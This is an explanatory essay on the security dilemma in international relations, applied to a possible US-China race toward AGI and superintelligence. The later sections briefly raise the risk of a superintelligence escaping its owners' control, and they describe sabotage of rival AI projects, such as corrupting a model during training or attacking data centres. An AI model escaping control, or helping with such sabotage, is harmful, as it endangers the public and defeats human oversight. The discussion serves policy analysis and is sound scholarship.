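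A greedy state has to lose more by sending the signal than a peaceful one does. Suppose some of a state's tanks are worth 10 to it if it wants them only for defence and 60 if it plans a conquest. If it scraps them and its rival responds by reducing its own forces, the state gains 40. A peaceful state comes out 30 ahead, while a greedy state would lose 20 and so keeps its tanks. The rival can therefore safely trust a state that scraps them. If scrapping only a tenth of the tanks drew the same response, a greedy state would gain 34 by pretending to be peaceful, so the gesture would not show the rival which type of state it faced.

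Sending the signal can also be dangerous if the rival is greedy. If a security seeker would lose 100 by scrapping its tanks when facing a greedy rival, it should scrap them only if it thinks the chance that its rival is greedy is below 23 percent. States that fear each other more than this would need another way to begin, such as a smaller reduction that a greedy state would still lose too much by imitating.

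In his 2005 book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, Kydd used this idea to explain the end of the Cold War. In December 1988, Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 troops without asking for anything in return. The cuts included thousands of tanks in Europe, which a government planning to invade Western Europe would have wanted to keep. The announcement fits Kydd's theory, but the Soviet Union also had economic reasons to reduce its army.

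### Afraid or greedy?

The political scientist Randall Schweller objected in 1996 that security-dilemma theory pays too little attention to states that want more than they have. He argued that if every state wanted only security and all of them knew it, none would have anything to fear. In his view, conflicts arise because some states really are aggressive, which gives their neighbours good reason to be afraid.

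Baliga and Sjöström's example partly answers this objection. Greedy states may have to exist somewhere for fear to begin, but two states can race without either being greedy. But Kydd's work gives Schweller some support. If peaceful states can usually find a convincing signal, races between them should be uncommon, and a rival that never sends one gives its neighbours a reason to worry.

Hitler is the strongest case for Schweller's side. The British thought that better diplomacy could have prevented World War I, so they tended to see Hitler as having limited and legitimate grievances. Jervis accepts that treating him this way would have suited a Germany that wanted only security, but says it "helped destroy Europe". Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, boasted in 1940 that Germany's enemies had left it alone during the risky years of its rearmament. A reviewer in The Spectator raised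 a related objection to Butterfield's book in 1951, warning that "the power of bad men" is never negligible.

World War I is harder to classify. The historian Fritz Fischer argued that Germany started it to become a world power. According to the Mises Institute, Butterfield rejected the claim that Germany alone was to blame and emphasised its justified fear of Russia's growing strength. Jervis considers the choice between the two explanations partly misleading. German leaders believed that war was the best way both to expand and to avoid losing influence, so greed and fear could have led them to do the same thing.

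### Can anyone measure offence and defence?

Critics also doubt that states can tell which of Jervis's four worlds they are in, because the same weapon can serve both attack and defense. At disarmament talks between the world wars, the Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga joked that whether a weapon was offensive depended on which end of it you were looking at. German tanks led the invasion of France in 1940, but France could have used a concentrated reserve of tanks to stop them. Egypt needed anti-aircraft missiles, which seem purely defensive, to protect its troops when it attacked Israel in 1973. Even forts can help an aggressor by protecting one of its borders while it attacks across another.

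Jervis replies that some weapons can be classified as offensive or defensive even if others are doubtful. Fixed guns can't be used to invade, and most countries at the disarmament talks agreed that heavy tanks and large mobile guns were especially useful for attack. But he admits that for most of the period from 1871 to 1914, states could not have told offensive weapons and strategies from defensive ones in Europe.

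Leaders in 1914 thought that attack had the advantage, and the war proved them wrong. This makes the theory hard to test. A researcher can use leaders' beliefs to explain why they acted as they did, but then has to explain where those beliefs came from. If the researcher uses the real balance between attack and defence instead, the theory implies that Europe in 1914 should have been relatively safe.

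### The missile gap and the case for arming

In *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997), Charles Glaser, who holds that arming can be a state's best option, calls the security dilemma the "rational foundation" of the spiral model. His reason is that states that want only security can compete without misunderstanding each other. Another set of course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare favours reserving the term "spiral model" for conflicts fuelled by misperception. The distinction affects what might stop a race. Leaders can correct a misunderstanding by learning more about their rival's motives. If they understand each other but arm because they can't rule out an attack, they may need better inspections or weapons that are less useful for striking first.

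Emery-Xu and colleagues used the supposed missile gap as an example of a race driven by a false belief. It involved reasonable caution as well as misperception. In the late 1950s, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union might have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign, and satellite photographs helped disprove it the following year.

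Spiral theorists see the missile gap as evidence that fear of an imaginary danger can create a real one. The United States then deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In 1962 Nikita Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba, partly to make up for Soviet weakness, and by about 1970 the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States.

Deterrence theorists think the missile gap shows the danger of appearing weak. Khrushchev had boasted about his missiles while demanding that Western troops leave Berlin, so American leaders had real reasons to worry. They also had no reliable count of Soviet missiles until satellites provided one.

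In a 1967 speech, Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said that the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. But he defended the original decision, saying that the government had to prepare for what the Soviet Union was capable of building. By Glaser's standard, the early build-up may have been reasonable even though the fear behind it was mistaken. This defence is weaker for decisions made after satellites had disproved the missile gap, although the United States still couldn't know how many missiles the Soviet Union would build next.

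More information would not necessarily have made the 1950s safer. Jervis points out that the United States and the Soviet Union both relied on bombers and missiles that an enemy could destroy on the ground. If their leaders had fully understood this, they would have felt more pressure to strike first. Some American analysts therefore argued in the late 1950s and early 1960s that both countries would benefit if the Soviet Union protected its missiles better. A Soviet government that expected its missiles to survive an attack would have less reason to fire them in a crisis.

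## When states race for AGI: what the security dilemma explains

American and Soviet leaders could at least assume that they controlled their own missiles. A government that builds AGI may be unable to control it, so its rivals have reason to fear the project even if the government's intentions are peaceful. Most writers who apply the security dilemma to AI focus on the United States and China. Many concentrate on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly every task and might follow soon after AGI.

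### Is it an arms race?

Several critics think "arms race" is the wrong name for this rivalry. Remco Zwetsloot, Helen Toner and Jeffrey Ding argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2018 that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a weapon, and that the American and Chinese AI industries depend on each other. One country's progress can therefore benefit the other. Heather Roff argued in 2019 that the competition covers many technologies, most of which are not weapons, and that calling it an arms race could make it more dangerous.

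Scholars usually identify an arms race by unusually fast growth in military budgets or forces, but in 2021 the defence analyst Paul Scharre cited an estimate that AI research made up less than 1 percent of the US defence budget. He still saw a security dilemma, because armed forces that fear falling behind may deploy AI before testing it properly.

These are good reasons not to treat all AI as a weapon. They are weaker for AGI, because companies fund most of the attempts to build it and military budgets don't include that money. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe the largest corporate efforts as "AI Manhattan Projects". A company's commercial motives also may not reassure a foreign government, which has to consider who could take over the finished system.

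Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the rivalry is real and military. He expected superintelligence to bring a decisive advantage comparable only with nuclear weapons, thought China might be able to compete for it, and feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent. If he is right, the comparison with electricity fails, because the first country to generate electricity couldn't use it to disarm the others.

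Later that year, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. But *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) notes that most American policymakers still wanted a general lead in technology, which does not require a race to superintelligence. The evidence for rivalry is therefore stronger than the evidence that governments are racing to AGI.

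### Telling a dangerous project from an ordinary one

In Jervis's framework, the dilemma is mildest when states can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. This is difficult with AI because a model that finds flaws in software can help its owner repair them or exploit them. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that nobody can count AI the way they count aircraft, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Two states could each believe they would win a war, especially if one had secretly broken into the other's networks.

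Katzke and Futerman think a project to build superintelligence would be easier to identify than military AI in general. They draw on Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who argue that arms control is most likely to succeed when a technology's military and civilian uses look different and when the technology is not deeply embedded in the economy. AI in general meets neither condition, but a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres, and no other industry would yet depend on its output.

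Companies can use the same chips to serve customers and to train their next model, which weakens this argument. A satellite can find a data center but can't show what the computers inside are doing. Katzke and Futerman accept that identification would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power.

### Does moving first pay?

According to Katzke and Futerman, the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage only if progress were so sudden that rivals could neither catch up nor intervene, and only if the new system could overcome nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI might overcome deterrence by locating submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by improving missile defence enough to stop retaliation.

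The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could defeat such methods, even if a superintelligence had designed them. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) also considers the possibility that AGI would mainly give more people the means of destruction and leave the nuclear balance much as it is.

Nobody can test these claims yet, but leaders' beliefs may matter more than the facts, as in 1914. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state that fears for its nuclear deterrent may be quick to fire in a crisis, even if its fear is unfounded.

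### Can states verify restraint?

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms-control treaties are rare because transparency conflicts with security. Inspectors need to see enough to confirm that a state is keeping its promise, but if they see too much they may learn how to attack it. An inspector checking that a data centre isn't training a forbidden model might also discover what the armed forces use the centre for.

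Katzke and Futerman suggest that states could reduce this problem by keeping their largest training projects away from computers that run military AI. They suggest combining satellite monitoring with whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into chips. Hendrycks and colleagues propose AI inspectors that would examine code on site and report only whether a project complied. They call the idea speculative. Each government would also have to trust that the other had not tampered with the inspector.

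Verification may also get harder over time. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which inspectors would struggle to monitor.

### Can talk of a race start one?

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, separated the dangers of race rhetoric from those of a real race. If developers and governments believe they are in a race, they may cut corners on safety and cooperate less, whether or not anyone else is racing. Baliga and Sjöström's model supports this concern. In it, even a small chance that a rival is committed to building can lead others to build, until everyone does.

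Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They don't see the secrecy or technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they find little sign in China's public statements or behaviour that it is trying to reach superintelligence first. The United States has also allowed Nvidia to sell China its powerful H200 chips under certain conditions, which a country determined to win at any cost would be unlikely to do.

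This evidence covers only what governments do in public, and a state with a secret project would have good reason to look relaxed. Some Chinese companies are also openly ambitious. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) mentions that the head of Alibaba announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment.

American companies and politicians also have an interest in describing AI development as a race. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that they use this description to oppose safety rules. He quotes OpenAI's warning to the US government that the Chinese Communist Party is "determined to overtake us by 2030". He thinks deregulation would add little security, because the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months. But a warning can serve a company's interests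 and still be true, and a small gap in test scores doesn't rule out a larger lead later.

Rhetoric can frighten a rival even when the speaker considers it defensive. In 2024, Dario Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Katzke and Futerman point out that such language gives China and Russia clear reason to worry about their security. Jervis found the same problem in Acheson's defence of NATO, which assumed that only a guilty country could feel threatened.

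### When winning brings no security

*The Manhattan Trap* argues that the assumption used to justify a race to superintelligence also implies that racing is dangerous. Racing makes sense, it argues, only if superintelligence would defeat the armed forces of a great power. A system that strong would also threaten its owner's survival if it escaped control. The sudden progress needed for such an advantage would leave little time to develop controls, and competition would shorten that time further. Even a system that obeyed its operators would give a few people enough power to overthrow their own country's democracy.

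Katzke and Futerman conclude that the states are in a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt, and that imperfect verification could be enough to sustain restraint. How much trust the states need depends on how dangerous racing is, which differs between their two illustrations.

In one scenario, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. It regards loss of control and Chinese dominance as equally bad. A government concerned only with survival would build the superintelligence, because 10 percent is less than 20. It would hold back only if it were more than 90 percent sure that China would also hold back.

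With their payoff table, a state needs far less trust in its rival to hold back. If the larger payoff in each unequal outcome goes to the state that races, as a stag hunt requires, mutual restraint is worth 10, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and restraint alone 0. A state should then hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11 percent chance that its rival will too. In the table, even a successful race is much worse than peace, while the first illustration counts only the risk of losing control. If war and tyranny raised the total risk of racing from 10 to 50 percent, the trust needed in the first illustration would fall from 90 to 50 percent. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, so they can't say which figure is closer to the truth.

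Aschenbrenner's answer to the danger was to race harder. He argued that a country with a comfortable lead could use some of it to work on safety at the critical moment, and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. The 2013 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman partly supports him, since a leader that knows it is well ahead can be more careful without falling behind.

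However, a large and visible lead gives a rival a reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman argue that the rival would hold back if it thought it could still win, but then the race would be so close that the leader would have no time to spare for safety. Rendall and colleagues add that the leader's government must want to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does.

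In the ordinary security dilemma, a state can relax once it is convinced that its rival is peaceful. With superintelligence, it must also believe that its rival is competent, because even a peaceful government could lose control of the system and cause a disaster. Each side therefore has a selfish reason to make the other's work safer. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing solutions for controlling AI in the same way. However, safer technology may encourage states to take more risks with it, a danger that Stafford and colleagues identified.

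### Sabotage as a deterrent

If a state could control its superintelligence, its rivals would have a different reason to stop it. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that no great power will do nothing while another gains the means to dominate it. They call the resulting deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction. A state that tries to build superintelligence should expect its rivals to disable the project, so it has less reason to start.

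Rivals would begin with espionage and could then escalate to hidden sabotage, such as corrupting a model during training. If that failed, they could openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's power or cooling systems and, as a last resort, fire missiles at it. Burying the data centre would be a poor defence, because construction would take three to five times as long and rivals could interfere before it was finished.

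The threat works only if sabotage is effective and unlikely to start a war. Suppose a rival's project has a 30 percent chance of ending in domination or disaster, and a war would be just as bad. Sabotage that succeeds half the time removes 15 percentage points of risk, which justifies a 5 percent chance of war. If it succeeds only one time in ten, it removes 3 points, which doesn't justify the same chance of war.

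*Against racing to AGI* gives reasons to doubt that sabotage would keep working. Destroying a data centre doesn't stop progress in algorithms and chips, so a later project might need fewer computers and be harder to find. If developers also learned to defend themselves against hackers, rivals would have to rely on the threat of missile strikes, which would make deterrence dangerously unstable.

Governments may also be less willing to attack than Hendrycks and colleagues suppose. The United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but didn't, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a war against a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But they think a state might take that risk if its rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly, much as the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba.

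MAIM may also give states a reason to strike first, which weakens the analogy with nuclear deterrence. Under mutual assured destruction, neither side gains by striking first because the other can still retaliate. But a state that sabotages its rival's AI project and protects its own may take the lead. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest safeguards, including an understanding that neither side will fortify its data centres, agreed steps of escalation, and inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services.

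Those inspections weaken their case against a voluntary moratorium, which they reject partly because states couldn't verify it and partly because armed forces want the abilities it would forbid. But if a state can't tell whether its rival is obeying a treaty, it will also struggle to decide which project to sabotage. Intelligence-gathering good enough to make MAIM work would provide much of what a treaty needs.

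### Which game is it?

A state doesn't face defeat if its rival really holds back, though the prospect of defeat is often given as the reason states can't stop. If winning is worth 1 and a disaster is worth −D, the race stops being a prisoner's dilemma when the probability of disaster exceeds 1/(1 + D). This threshold is 10 percent if a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. The fear of defeat only raises how much a state must trust its rival before holding back.

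Roussel and colleagues apply similar reasoning to a moratorium. Each of two states chooses to race or pause. A state that races and wins faces a 15 percent risk of disaster. Pausing slows a state down but makes its superintelligence completely safe. Each state values its own safe win at 1 and, in their most hostile case, its rival's safe win at 0. If the two are equally capable and luck plays a modest part, a state that races while the other pauses wins 82 percent of the time. The table uses their formula to show how a state's expected payoff changes the worse a disaster would be.

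| Cost of disaster | Both pause | Pauses alone | Races alone | Both race | Trust needed before pausing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 0.28 | Races whatever the rival does |
| 2 | 0.50 | −0.06 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 79% |
| 5 | 0.50 | −0.43 | 0.08 | −0.33 | 20% |
| 10 | 0.50 | −1.04 | −0.53 | −1.08 | Pauses whatever the rival does |

The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt at a cost of about 1.6, and pausing becomes the better choice in every case at about 8.9. Both thresholds fall if luck matters more or if the loser shares some of the benefits.

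When one state is ahead, it may also pause while the laggard races, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call Subversion. For example, a leader might have an 88 percent chance of winning when both states race or both pause. If the harm from a disaster is set at 2, this leader prefers to pause even while the laggard races, although its chance of winning falls to 62 percent. The laggard keeps racing unless the harm exceeds about 3.6. A leader may therefore be sincere in pausing and still fail to stop its rival from racing.

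The model may overstate the benefits of a pause. Two states that pause still produce a superintelligence that is certain to be safe, so the pause is closer to careful development than to a ban. If pausing left a 5 percent risk of disaster and everything else stayed the same, the cost at which equal rivals could sustain a joint pause would rise from 1.6 to 2.7. The race also happens only once in the model, so neither state can resume racing after seeing the other cheat.

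Roussel and colleagues believe that the perceived harm from a disaster is rising. They cite a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, which more than 30,000 people signed, and the government safety institutes that followed. This is weak evidence about the views of the people who would decide. In November 2026, Donald Trump called the technology "almost completely good", though he also said that "we have to be careful".

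Leaders may also knowingly accept a high risk. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the physicist Arthur Compton would tolerate no more than a three in a million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. They fear that officials in an AI race would accept a risk above 10 percent if the alternative were falling behind.

Two governments could agree on all the mathematics and still disagree about which game they are playing, because they hold different beliefs about the risk of disaster, whether AI can be controlled, and whether cheating can be detected. A government that thinks disaster is improbable, or no worse than defeat, will race. One that fears disaster but expects extra time to make AI controllable has reason to want a pause, while one that expects control to remain impossible should want a lasting ban. Even a government that would prefer a pause or a ban may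 race out of fear if it believes its rival could cheat undetected.

### What the US-China dialogue signals

Official talks offer some evidence on whether the United States and China can change each other's beliefs. Their first dialogue on AI, in Geneva in 2024, achieved little. The Carnegie Endowment explains that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign-policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its controls on chip exports.

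Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 that their governments would talk about AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In September they established a regular dialogue and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "Super Intelligence".

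In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides also expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen later that month. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed to keep humans involved in every military decision made using AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes, however, that no written statement from the talks included this.

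Under Kydd's theory of costly signals, these steps reveal little about either side's motives, because a government that planned to race could also attend the talks, open a hotline and make an unwritten promise without slowing its research. Messages that require no sacrifice can still help, as Baliga and Sjöström showed, but rivals often discount them. Asia Times quotes a Chinese commentator who called Trump's approach a tactical move before the midterm elections in early November and predicted that hostility would become more obvious afterwards. Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting came after the vote, which is weak evidence against that prediction.

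Using the incident channel would be a stronger signal than creating it. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology-policy specialist Paul Triolo says each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents, and the two would then need to agree on when to notify each other. An honest report would reveal something about a country's most advanced systems and their failures. This would hurt a government with a secret project more than one without, so a record of prompt reports would be hard to fake. Silence would be harder to interpret, because it could mean that nothing had gone wrong or that a government was hiding an incident.

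The United States would give up much more by relaxing export controls, so doing so could be stronger evidence of its intentions. It would also help China catch up if China were racing, just as scrapping tanks is dangerous when the neighbour is greedy. The Carnegie Endowment opposes any deal that trades chips for Chinese promises on safety.
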